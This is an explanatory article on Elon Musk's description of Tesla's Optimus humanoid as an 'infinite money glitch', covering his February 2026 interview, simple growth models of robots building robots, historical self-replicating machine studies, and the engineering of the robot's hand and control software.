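# Elon Musk's "infinite money glitch": Tesla Optimus, robots that build robots, and humanoid manufacturing in the United States

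## What did Musk say about Optimus in February 2026?

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric carmaker, is developing for general physical work. It has roughly the shape of a person, with two arms and two hands, so that it can work in places designed for people. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the project in August 2021. A first prototype walked on stage without a tether on 30 September 2022, when Musk guessed that Tesla would make the robot, possibly in millions, for less than $20,000 apiece. He said people could probably buy one "within three to five years", according to Fortune (2022). A second generation followed in December 2023. By October 2026 Tesla had begun production on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, according to Hu's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (2026). Musk was aiming for deliveries to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes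 Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). The robot is central to what Musk tells investors, and he expects about 80 per cent of Tesla's value to come from it eventually, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025).

Musk made his case for Optimus in a long interview released on Thursday 5 February 2026 (date inferred from Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'*). The interviewers were Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long conversations, many of them about AI, and John Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, who interviews founders over a pint of beer for a series called Cheeky Pint. They talked for more than two and a half hours about robots, data centres in orbit, chip factories, China and the federal debt. Both hosts published the conversation with a full transcript, Patel as *In 36 months, the cheapest place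 to put AI will be space* and Collison as *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*.

Musk also discussed xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, which he ran but which did not belong to Tesla. Two days before the interview appeared, The Information's *Inside Musk's Merger, Palantir's Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026) covered xAI's $250 billion merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Tesla therefore owned the robot but not the large AI model that Musk wanted to direct it. In a call a few months earlier, which Investing.com published as *Earnings call transcript* (2025), he had told investors that Tesla's own models were perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of Grok's size, small enough to run inside a car, and that Grok handled the robot's speech. In February he gave Grok a larger role, organising groups of robots and assigning them tasks, for example in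 building a factory. Collison asked whether xAI and Tesla should therefore merge, and Musk deflected with a reminder about discussing public companies. Hu reported that by October 2026 SpaceX and Tesla had set up special committees on a possible merger, which Musk cautioned was not certain.

### The phrase

In a video game, an infinite money glitch is a programming error that lets players get unlimited in-game currency. It usually works by duplicating items. For example, a player might discover that dropping an item at the moment the game saves leaves two copies of it. The player can then sell one copy, keep the other and repeat the process indefinitely.

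A robot that can build robots resembles the duplicated item, except that its copies can also make copies. One robot makes a second, the two make two more, and the owner can send any of them out to earn money instead of building more. A few days before the interview came out, Musk called Optimus "the first Von Neumann machine", as Shaikh (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet*. The name honours John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the theory of machines that reproduce themselves. The comparison with a game is loose in one respect, which Collison soon pointed out. A duplicate in a game costs nothing, whereas a robot takes metal, magnets, chips and electricity.

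"Infinite money machine" is a paraphrase. Both published transcripts have "glitch" at the point where Musk names Optimus, and he had used the word before. "Optimus at scale is the infinite money glitch," he told investors on 22 October 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He gave a different reason then. He said a robot could probably do five times as much work in a year as a person because it can run day and night and stay plugged in while it works. Longer hours alone would account for nearly all of that, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. Musk added that AI can raise people's productivity only so far, while AI with a body has no real limit. Replacing a person with a robot that does five times the work multiplies output only once. The October argument did not include robots building more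 robots, which would let output keep multiplying.

### The exchange

In February 2026, Musk was discussing xAI's business plan with Collison when he said he would be surprised if, by the end of the year, AI could not do anything that a person can do at a computer. He regarded this as the limit for software without a body. Such software can move electrons and make people more productive, he said, but it can do nothing else useful until there are physical robots, at which point capability becomes "essentially" unlimited. "I call Optimus the infinite money glitch," he added. Collison supplied the reason, "Because you can use them to make more Optimuses," and Musk answered, "Yeah."

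Musk began his own explanation with the improvement of each robot. He said three things are growing exponentially: digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and electromechanical dexterity, meaning how well the motors and hands can move. The usefulness of a robot is roughly the three multiplied together. If they grow at rates *a*, *b* and *c*, their product grows as e^((a+b+c)t), which is still exponential, at the sum of the three rates. If each of the three doubled in a year, the robot would be eight times as useful at the end of it. Musk then turned to copying. He said that the robot can start making the robots, and that the result is a "recursive multiplicative exponential", or "a supernova".

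That expression combines two kinds of growth, in the robots' quality and in their number. Either could happen without the other. A factory staffed by people could build better and better robots, and mediocre robots could in principle build more robots of the same quality.

Economists traditionally count four factors of production: land, labour, capital and enterprise. A robot supplies labour. Collison asked whether land prices also mattered, and suggested that if copper or some other input ran short, Optimus was "not quite an infinite money glitch". "Well, infinity is big. So no, not infinite," Musk replied. He instead described an economy "many, many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) larger than the present one, and suggested "like a million" as a figure. To support it, he said that harnessing a millionth of the sun's energy would mean an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's,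 give or take a factor of ten.

Musk had earlier used the same figure of 100,000 for electricity, saying that a millionth of the sun's energy would be about 100,000 times what civilisation now generates. Applying the figure to the economy assumes that output rises in proportion to power, and he later said that electricity is a reasonable proxy for the economy. Collison had asked about land and copper, but Musk answered with the sun's energy, which limits how large an economy could get only if nothing else runs out first. Patel then took the conversation back to xAI.

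### The manufacturing claims

Patel returned to Optimus and asked how America could build humanoids at scale and as cheaply as China. Musk named real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale as three hard problems. He said the hand's motors and mechanics are harder than those of the rest of the robot combined, and that he had seen no other robot, even in a demonstration, whose hand had all the degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) of a human hand. He then said, "Optimus will have that. Optimus does have that." Because he switched from "will" to "does", it is unclear whether the finished hand existed in February.

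Musk relied on Tesla's work on self-driving cars for the robot's intelligence. A Tesla takes in about one and a half gigabytes of video a second and reduces it to two kilobytes a second of commands, and a robot has to do essentially the same with the same chips. Patel pointed out that a robot has dozens of things to control, whereas a car has only a few. He added that Tesla's customers produced millions of hours of driving data by using their cars, but nobody will use a robot that does not yet work. Musk conceded that this was an important limitation. He proposed an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 robots, and maybe 20,000 or 30,000, would practise tasks by themselves while millions of simulated robots did the same. The physical robots were meant to close the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a robot tries in the real world what it learned in simulation.

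Musk stressed that Optimus has no existing supply chain. Tesla had to design its own actuators (the units of motor, gears, electronics and sensors that move each joint), and he could think of no part that came from a catalogue, except perhaps the capacitors. He said the output of any new factory follows an S-curve, growing agonisingly slowly at first, then exponentially, then levelling off. The curve for Optimus would be stretched out because so many of its parts are new. "But it will get to a million," he said, meaning a million robots a year. He thought version 3 (also called V3 or Gen 3), the model Tesla intends to mass-produce, was the right one for that volume, and that Tesla would want version 4 before going to ten million.

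Patel brought up the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, with its humanoids at $6,000 or $13,000, and asked whether Tesla hoped to get its bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in one robot, below such prices. Musk replied that Optimus will cost more, though "not a lot more", because it stands 5 feet 11 inches tall, has to carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating, and has far more intelligence on board. He said the cost will fall very quickly as Optimus robots start building Optimus robots. He gave no figure for the cost or for how quickly it will fall.

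Musk said the first robots would do simple, dependable tasks and would be most useful early on in operations that run around the clock. Patel asked what share of the human work at a Gigafactory, Tesla's name for its largest plants, a version 3 robot could do. In Cheeky Pint's transcript, Musk guessed maybe 10 to 20 per cent, maybe more, but said "I don't know". People would still do most of the work on that guess, and Musk expected Tesla to employ more of them, with the output of cars and robots per person rising dramatically.

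Patel then pointed out that reaching a million robots seems to require the manufacturing strength that the robots are supposed to provide, and that China already has more of it. Musk answered that "you can close that recursive loop pretty quickly", and agreed when Collison asked whether a small number of robots would be enough. After that, he said, Tesla could "maybe" try for tens of millions a year. He said a country that made hundreds of millions a year would be by far the most competitive in the world, and he saw no other way for the United States to keep up with China, which has four times as many people. Later still, Patel reminded Musk of having said that Optimus and AI would bring double-digit economic growth rates "within a matter of years", and Musk replied, "I think that's right."

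### How far to trust the dates

Musk said in the same interview that he sets deadlines at the 50th percentile, the most aggressive date he thinks has an even chance of being met, "which means that it'll be late half the time". If his dates work this way, a plan that depends on several of them will probably be late. For example, if three pieces of work each have an even chance of being on time, and none affects the others, all three will be on time in one case out of eight. Musk also acknowledged that there are physical limits to how fast anyone can scale up a factory, and that nobody can start making a million of something a year overnight.

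Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes detailed commentaries on AI, does not trust Musk's timelines even as median estimates. "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing," he wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, under the heading "Bounded Distrust". The distrust is bounded because he thinks Musk's other types of statement deserve varying degrees of trust. He calls Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things that are plainly false, but also credits him with great companies and with getting some very important matters right. For instance, he more or less accepted Musk's plan to train the robots by self-play, though he could not see why it would give Musk an edge. He also remarked that deadlines a team will meet half the time are really targets, and that they do harm unless everyone is content to miss them.

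Mowshowitz responded drily to the list of three hard problems with "Is that all?", and found "infinite money glitch" an odd phrase for the technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that prediction fails. He also disputed the order in which Musk expects things to happen. He argued that physical robots already exist and that what is missing is the ability to control them properly. An AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer could also steer a robot remotely, like a character in a video game. If that is right, software without a body is much less limited than Musk claimed, and the digital worker Musk expected by the end of 2026 would supply a good part of the robot's intelligence, though not its hand or the factory to build it.

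Mowshowitz's rule about timelines applies to only part of the interview, because Musk gave no date for making a million robots a year, for the fall in cost or for version 4. The closest he came to a date for robots building robots was "pretty quickly".

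## How would robots that build robots make money?

A robot makes money for its owner if its work is worth more than it costs to build and run. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. The robot would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The example leaves out electricity and repairs, and assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person.

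A robot like that would be a very good investment, but a factory staffed by people could make only as many as its workers had time to build. Musk's claim depends on removing this limit by having some of the robots build more. The robots doing the building would earn nothing in the meantime, but their owner would have more to hire out later.

### A model of the loop

Suppose an owner has N robots. Each gives h hours a year to making robots, measured in human-equivalent hours, so a robot that runs for 6,000 hours at half a person's pace supplies 3,000. One new robot takes L hours of labour, counted along the whole supply chain from the mine to the final test. A share d of the robots wears out each year. The robots then build hN/L new ones a year and lose dN, which gives

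dN/dt = (h/L − d)N

The stock grows at the rate h/L − d, and its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by that rate.

Musk gave none of these numbers in the interview, so the values here are illustrative. Let h be 3,000 hours, L be 1,000 hours and d be 0.33, so a robot lasts about three years. Each robot then builds three others a year, the growth rate is 2.67, and the stock doubles in 0.26 of a year, or about three months. A thousand robots would become a million in about two years and seven months.

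The owner could then stop expanding. Replacing worn-out robots would take 11 per cent of the robots' time, and the owner could sell the other 89 per cent. At $30 an hour, a million robots would bring in about $80 billion a year, which is roughly the kind of return that "infinite money glitch" implies. The initial thousand robots would have cost $30 million at Binder's price.

The number of robots grows only if a robot does more hours of work in its lifetime than it takes to build one. In the example, a robot works about 9,000 hours, enough to build nine robots. If each robot took 3,000 hours to build, the number of robots would double in about a year, and if each took 9,000 hours, the robots could only just replace themselves. The starting number matters much less, since beginning with 1,000 robots instead of 10,000 would delay the millionth by about ten months.

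The model includes only labour. Robots also need machine tools, buildings, power stations and metal, and the supply of these has to grow with the number of robots. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, included them in a calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The calculation applies von Neumann's method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate to the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Robots and chips make up so little of this economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth.

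A fully automated loop would therefore probably take a year or more to double, several times as long as an estimate based on labour alone. That would still be very fast compared with robot production of all kinds today, which doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open.

### The work left to people

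So far we have assumed that robots do all the work. Suppose instead that they do a share c of it and people do the rest. Every new robot then needs (1 − c)L hours of human labour, however many robots the owner already has. If people can supply a total of H hours a year, production cannot exceed H/((1 − c)L) robots a year, compared with H/L if people did all the work. Robots can therefore multiply output per human worker by at most 1/(1 − c).

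Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the limit on how much faster a program can run when extra processors help with only part of it. The table applies it to 10,000 people who each work 1,800 hours a year, again assuming each robot takes 1,000 hours of labour to build.

| Share of the work done by robots | Human hours per robot | Most robots per year | Output per worker |
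|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 18,000 | 1× |
| 10% | 900 | 20,000 | 1.11× |
| 20% | 800 | 22,500 | 1.25× |
| 50% | 500 | 36,000 | 2× |
| 90% | 100 | 180,000 | 10× |
| 95% | 50 | 360,000 | 20× |
| 99% | 10 | 1,800,000 | 100× |

By this formula, Musk's guess of 10 to 20 per cent for version 3 at a Gigafactory would raise output per worker by 11 to 25 per cent. Any manufacturer would welcome that gain, but it would not compound. At 20 per cent, 1,500 robots could do all of the robots' share of the work, and the factory would have no robot-making work for any more. The workforce would keep making 22,500 robots a year, and the stock would stop growing at about 68,000, when as many robots would wear out each year as the factory made. The small number of robots that Musk thought sufficient could therefore do the robots' share, but people would still have to do the rest.

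Robots' share of the labour across the whole supply chain may be lower still, because much of the work of making a robot is done in mines, refineries and chip plants. If the Gigafactory accounted for a third of the labour and robots did 20 per cent of the work there, they would do about 7 per cent of the total, and output per worker would rise by about 7 per cent.

Closure is the engineering term for a self-copying system's ability to supply everything it needs, measured here by the share c. It matters more than speed. If the robots in the 20 per cent case worked twice as fast, 750 of them could do the work of 1,500, but the factory would still make 22,500 a year. Raising c from 20 to 90 per cent would multiply output by eight, and going from 90 to 99 per cent would multiply it by another ten. The limit set by human labour disappears only at 100 per cent.

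Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that a few tasks left to people would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because robots would have freed people from the other 19 tasks. Binder expects that someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last task by then. If the economy doubled every year, 20-fold growth would take a little over four years.

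The argument is good for the case Binder considers, in which AI can already do people's cognitive work. It is much weaker for a robot that can do a fifth of the work, where the same reasoning allows growth of only 25%. It also assumes that people who leave one job can do another. A former assembly worker might soon learn to load parts into a machine, but would need years to learn to repair a precision grinder.

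### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

In the 1940s, von Neumann began to study machines that copy themselves. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his first version, the kinematic machine, which moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part and checks it against the instructions. If it is the wrong part, the machine throws it back and tries another. Once it has joined the parts into a new machine, it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches that machine on.

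Von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy, so the tape does not have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a self-reproducing machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann also designed a mathematical version on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, and proved that a pattern on the grid could reproduce itself.

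The proof showed that self-copying machines are logically possible, but it left open how much a real one must make for itself. Von Neumann noted that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. The NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. An Optimus that fits the last arm to another Optimus would be building robots in much the same sense. The kinematic machine has the same weakness, because its sophisticated parts are supplied to it.

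In the summer of 1980, a NASA team spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara designing a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and copy itself from lunar soil. The factory was meant to reproduce its own mass in a year. The team divided closure into matter, energy and information, meaning the factory has to make all its parts, power itself and control the whole process. It also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough.

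Closing the gaps is hard because each new machine requires parts of its own. A factory that lacks ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine contains parts the factory may also lack. NASA's team showed that the list of parts stays finite only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. Starting with 1,000 parts, an average of 0.5 leads to a total of 2,000, and an average of 0.9 leads to 10,000.

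Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a system could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure of matter. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts" because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them itself. NASA's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team then calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. In every case it considered, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the materials. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Because the last tenth required so much more soil, the team thought it might be better to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

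NASA measured these percentages by weight, which makes closure look easier than measuring by work would. A chip weighs almost nothing, but making one takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. Robots that could produce 95 per cent of a robot by weight might still do a much smaller share of the work needed to build it.

Musk described a similar division for making satellites on the Moon. According to Cheeky Pint's transcript, he would make the solar cells and radiators there from lunar silicon and aluminium, and send the chips from Earth because they are light. Tesla can likewise buy whatever its robots cannot make, but its output can then grow only as fast as its suppliers' output, however many robots it has. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the compact gears in a robot's joints, currently limits world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

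An industrial economy already has complete closure if it includes people. A NASA team compared an industrial nation to a growing organism of humans and machines that reproduces itself. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be, and thought it highly unlikely that industry on Earth would soon do without people. It expected automation to go only as far and as fast as was profitable.

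Experiments since then have concentrated on assembly. Between 2001 and 2003, Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University worked on robots that assemble copies of themselves (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The group defined replication as assembling a working robot from "passive components", so somebody else could supply the components. In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Moses and Chirikjian (2020) still treated replication from raw materials as a goal, reviewed the principles needed to reach it, and suggested that 3D printing could help.

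Work on lunar designs has continued. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts with the materials available on the Moon and works up through purification to 3D-printed parts, so that the design uses only what the factory can obtain. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls closure of nearly 100 per cent the most critical issue, and says it must cover every component and every tool used to make the components.

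Musk has long been interested in part of this problem. In 2016 he told Tesla's shareholders that the greatest potential lay in "building the machine that makes the machine", according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a history of the idea. By February 2026 he was claiming much more, writing that Optimus would be capable of "building civilization by itself on any viable planet", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus' most sci-fi potential yet*. With no suppliers on the planet, the robots would need complete closure, making even their own chips.

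### How far the cost would fall

Musk expects the cost of Optimus to "drop very quickly" once Optimus robots build Optimus robots. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to make, including $18,000 for labour. If robots do the same work for a tenth of the price, labour costs $1,800. The other $12,000, for materials, bought-in parts, energy and machinery, does not change, so the robot now costs $13,800, or 54 per cent less.

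Cheaper robots provide cheaper labour for making the next ones, but the cost falls "very quickly" only for the first generation or two and then settles. The earlier figures were 1,000 hours of labour per robot and 3,000 hours of work a year. If the owner charges 43 per cent of a robot's price each year for its work, 33 per cent to cover wear and 10 per cent as a return on the money invested, an hour's work by a $30,000 robot costs $4.30. A robot built with that labour costs $16,300. The next generation costs about $14,300 and the one after that $14,100, and the cost settles at about $14,000.

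Musk mentioned such a cost floor when explaining why SpaceX gave up carbon fibre for its Starship rocket. He said that in volume production, the cost of anything starts to approach the cost of its material. In this example, a million robots would need at least $12 billion of materials, parts, energy and machinery even if all the labour were free.

To lower the floor, robots would also have to mine, refine and make machine tools, because part of the $12,000 pays the wages of people in those industries. If labour also made up 60 per cent of that $12,000, and robots again did the work for a tenth of the price, the whole robot would cost about $7,300. Musk seems to have this in mind, since he told Patel and Collison that "we kind of need Optimus, frankly, to build ore refineries". But each step back along the supply chain requires robots that can do the work of another industry. Even if robots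 did all of this work, someone would still have to pay for ore, land and energy.

### Faster than exponential?

Musk's "recursive multiplicative exponential" would be ordinary compound growth unless the growth rates themselves keep rising, though the phrase suggests something faster. Multiplying his three exponential trends, in digital intelligence, chips and dexterity, gives another exponential whose growth rate is the sum of theirs. If the number of robots also grew at a constant rate, that rate would be added to the sum.

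Better robots could build more robots in a year. If h went from 3,000 to 6,000 hours in the earlier example, the doubling time would fall from three months to about six weeks. If h then kept doubling every year, the number of robots would grow faster than exponentially. This works only while robot labour is the limiting factor. When robots can do 20 per cent of the work, faster robots do not raise output. In Binder's automated economy, the pace depends mostly on the rest of the machinery.

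Robots could also speed up the three trends, for example by building chip factories or running experiments on new motors. That would justify the word "recursive", but Musk presented the trends as already under way and did not explain how Optimus would accelerate them.

### What the extra robots would earn

A robot fleet's income depends on prices as well as the number of robots. NASA's team calculated how long a self-replicating factory would take to repay its cost if it spent 20 years growing a thousandfold before selling anything. If each factory can produce goods worth α times its original cost every year, and annual inflation is I, repayment takes (1 + I)^20/(1,000α) years once sales begin. If α is 1, that is about two and a half days at 10 per cent inflation and about three years at 50 per cent.

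The calculation holds only if demand stays the same, as NASA's team acknowledged. The team warned that a replicating factory could flood a market, lowering prices and profits. In one of its examples, self-copying machines that extract gold from sea water would soon produce so much gold that it would lose its scarcity value. Video games can have the same problem when players duplicate currency, which makes it worth less.

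Robot labour could follow the same course. While robots are scarce, an owner might charge close to the $30 an hour that a person costs, which would bring in $90,000 a year for 3,000 hours of work. If rivals could multiply their robots too, competition would push the price down towards the cost of providing the work, which is about $2 an hour for the $14,000 robot. It would then bring in about $6,000 a year, of which about $4,600 would cover wear and $1,400 would be the owner's return. An owner would therefore make most of the money early, while few rivals could build robots.

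## Why are the hand and the robot's intelligence so hard?

How much of a factory's work robots can do depends mostly on their hands and the software that directs them. Robots that can lift and walk have existed for years. People on assembly lines still do many jobs that need fingers, such as plugging in a connector, threading a cable through a hole, or noticing that a clip has not clicked into place. As of December 2026, Tesla was still working on both the hand and the software.

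### What a human hand does

Engineers describe a hand partly by its degrees of freedom. They commonly count four for each of the four fingers, three for bending and one for moving sideways, and five for the thumb, which makes 21 without the wrist. Simple grasping needs far fewer, and a gripper with two jaws can pick up most small objects. The rest are useful for moving an object within the hand, as people do when they shift a pen into position for writing.

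The fingers contain almost no muscle. Most of their strength comes from muscles in the forearm, which pull on the finger bones through long tendons, while small muscles in the palm make finer adjustments. An adult can squeeze with a force of several hundred newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms, and can use the same hand to pick a raspberry without crushing it.

To choose the right force, a person relies on touch. If a finger and thumb hold an object of mass m from opposite sides, each squeezing with force F, the object stays up only if

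2μF ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup with a μ of 0.5 needs a squeeze of about 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25, it needs about 6. A camera can seldom measure friction in advance. Nerve endings in the fingertips detect the first tiny slip, and the hand tightens within about a tenth of a second, before its owner has thought about it.

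Human hands are also durable, because skin and tendons repair much of the wear overnight. A hand that closes every ten seconds for 6,000 hours a year closes more than two million times.

### How Optimus's hand works

Tesla has copied the human arrangement. Its 2022 prototype had hands with 11 degrees of freedom each, driven by six motors inside the hand. In November 2024 the company showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, driven by motors in the forearm. In a video, that hand caught tennis balls while a person controlled the robot remotely.

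Each motor turns gears that pull a tendon, a thin cable that runs through the wrist and bends a finger. Keeping the motors in the forearm makes the fingers slim and leaves room for stronger motors. But it also puts many small parts between the motor and the fingertip, and each of them causes problems.

Small motors spin fast but produce little turning force. Gears with a ratio of N multiply that force by N and divide the speed by N, but they also multiply the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by N². At a ratio of 100, the inertia is 10,000 times as large. The finger then cannot easily give way when it bumps into something, so the gear teeth take the shock. A lower ratio would let the finger give way more easily, but it would need a bigger motor.

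The tendon carries much more force than the fingertip applies. If it runs 8 millimetres from the centre of the knuckle and the fingertip is 80 millimetres away, its tension is ten times the force at the tip. Pressing with 20 newtons puts 200 newtons on the tendon, about the weight of 20 kilograms. If the tendon stretches by one millimetre, the knuckle turns by about 7 degrees and the fingertip moves by a centimetre.

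Friction reduces the cable's tension too. A cable that slides around bends totalling θ radians keeps a fraction e^(−μθ) of its pull, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With a μ of 0.1 and half a turn of bends, it loses 27 per cent. As the cable and its guides wear, μ changes, and the robot can no longer use the motor's torque to calculate accurately how hard its finger is pressing.

Musk did not explain in detail why he considered the hand harder than the rest of the robot combined, but a count of the joints makes the claim plausible. The 2022 prototype had 28 actuators outside its hands, while a pair of the newer hands has 44 degrees of freedom. A knee carries a heavier load than a finger, but there is room beside it for a large motor.

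### How long the hand lasts

Musk told Patel in February 2026 that Optimus "does have" a hand with all the freedom of a human one. But on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in July, he described this as still to come: "Optimus will have that capability." He also said that the robot had to be reliable because, when a 70-kilogram machine without wheels breaks down, somebody has to carry it away.

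In October an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest areas, along with custom gears whose reliability still worried the team, according to Lambert. Most of the other electromechanical design had begun to settle by then, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported. Musk said fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that a robot cannot heal as human skin does. One of his aims was a robot that would not wear out after a month of use. Softness and durability conflict because soft rubber grips well by moulding itself to an object but usually wears faster than a hard surface.

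At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, he said that demonstrating a robot is relatively easy but getting it to work reliably for long periods without engineers looking after it is hard, according to Cailian Press's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). Tesla was developing its own machines to cut the gears. Some of its methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones, but they had to be accurate to within microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. Ke Leixi's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手* (2026) described making a durable hand and reliable electromechanical parts as the biggest technical obstacle at the time.

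Short-lived hands would greatly slow the growth of a robot population that builds more robots. In the earlier example, each robot worked 3,000 hours a year, a new one took 1,000 hours to build, and the stock doubled in about three months. Suppose a pair of hands accounts for 200 of the 1,000 hours. If the hands last a year, replacing them hardly changes the doubling time. If they last a month, each robot needs about 2,400 hours a year to make replacement hands, which leaves only 600 hours for new robots, enough to build 0.6 of one. The example assumed that about 0.33 of the robots wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of only 0.27 a year (0.6 minus 0.33) and takes about 2.6 years to double.

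### From camera images to joint commands

Even a perfect hand needs a policy, the program that chooses a robot's next movements from what its sensors detect. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, told investors on the July call that Optimus uses the same end-to-end approach as Tesla's cars: pixels in, controls out. "End-to-end" means that one trained system covers the whole path, without separate hand-written programs for recognising objects and planning movements. Recent robot models of this kind usually work as follows:

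1. The cameras take pictures. The robot adds the current angle of every joint and an instruction, such as "put the bolts in the tray".
2. The software cuts each picture into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 lists. The words and joint angles become lists as well.
3. A neural network compares the lists with one another. The squares that show bolts gain influence over the result, and those that show the floor lose it.
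4. The network produces target angles for all the joints, usually for a short run of future moments, for example 50 sets of angles for the next second.
5. A much simpler controller at each joint compares the target with the actual angle, perhaps 1,000 times a second, and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference.
6. The robot takes new pictures and starts again, often before it has finished the previous run of movements.

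The simplest way to train the network is imitation. Engineers collect examples that pair what a robot sensed with what a skilled operator made it do, then adjust the network until its outputs match the operator's. But errors accumulate. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that the operator never reached, where it has no example to follow and will probably make a larger mistake.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 61 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9 per cent raises that of the whole task to 95 per cent. A robot that can notice a dropped bolt and pick it up again will succeed more often, so training for recovery matters as much as training for accuracy.

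### What carries over from the car

Musk's case for Tesla rests on the similarity between driving a car and controlling a robot. He described AI as mostly compressing and correlating two streams of data. A Tesla takes in about 750,000 times as much data in video as it puts out in commands, so its software must keep the right details. Musk told Patel and Collison that the leaves on a roadside tree do not matter, but that it may matter a great deal whether somebody in another car is looking at you. A robot also has to pick out the details that matter.

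Tesla's method has worked for cars, although slowly. By July 2026 its taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities, Elluswamy said, and the team behind the driving software was also working on Optimus. Much of the visual training for cars should also help a robot, for example to judge distances, follow moving objects and recognise people.

The car and the robot differ more in their outputs. A car's main controls are steering and speed. A robot with 28 joints in its body and 44 in its hands would have 72 controls. If every control had only ten settings, the car would have 100 possible combinations and the robot 10^72. Joints move together in patterns, so the number of useful combinations is far smaller, but Patel was right that the difference is large. The data rates are much closer, since sending 72 four-byte targets 50 times a second takes only about 14 kilobytes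 a second, compared with two kilobytes a second for the car.

Driving data is also little help with touch, which a hand needs for almost everything it does. A good driver avoids touching anything except the road, so millions of hours of driving contain no information about how hard to push a connector or what a stripped screw feels like.

Patel also objected that Tesla can't collect training data for Optimus the way it does for its cars, and Musk agreed. Musk expected Tesla to have 10 million cars on the road soon. If each drove for an hour a day, together they would drive about 3.7 billion hours a year. The cars record the driver's steering and pedal movements along with the video, so every trip can provide examples of what a driver saw and did, which a model needs to learn by imitation. A video of a person assembling a gearbox shows the movements but not the forces, and the person's fingers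 often hide the most important details.

Collison said that compelling demonstrations of self-driving cars had existed ten years earlier, but the services were only then expanding, and nobody yet had a compelling demonstration of a really advanced hand. Musk answered that Tesla had already been working on humanoids for five or six years and could reuse much of its work on cars. Reusing that work should speed up development of the vision software, but it does little for touch.

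### The Optimus Academy

After the October 2026 earnings call, Hu described how Tesla is addressing the shortage of data. Optimus first learns the basics from human data, then improves through extensive practice in simulation and in the real world.

Elluswamy had listed the sources of human data in July. Tesla can record workers in its factories, and a dedicated team produces a relatively small number of high-quality demonstrations for the final part of this training. The internet adds videos of people working in factories and homes. He said the robot's human shape makes all this material useful, since a robot with similar arms and hands can copy a person's movements more directly. Software still has to estimate each finger's position from the video and translate it into angles for the robot's joints, which have slightly different lengths and different limits from a person's.

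The second stage is the Optimus Academy, where robots would practise with their own bodies. In October, Musk planned to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots there, down from a possible 30,000 in February, and compared the training to raising a toddler (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Tesla was still building the Academy in December, according to Phoenix Tech's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

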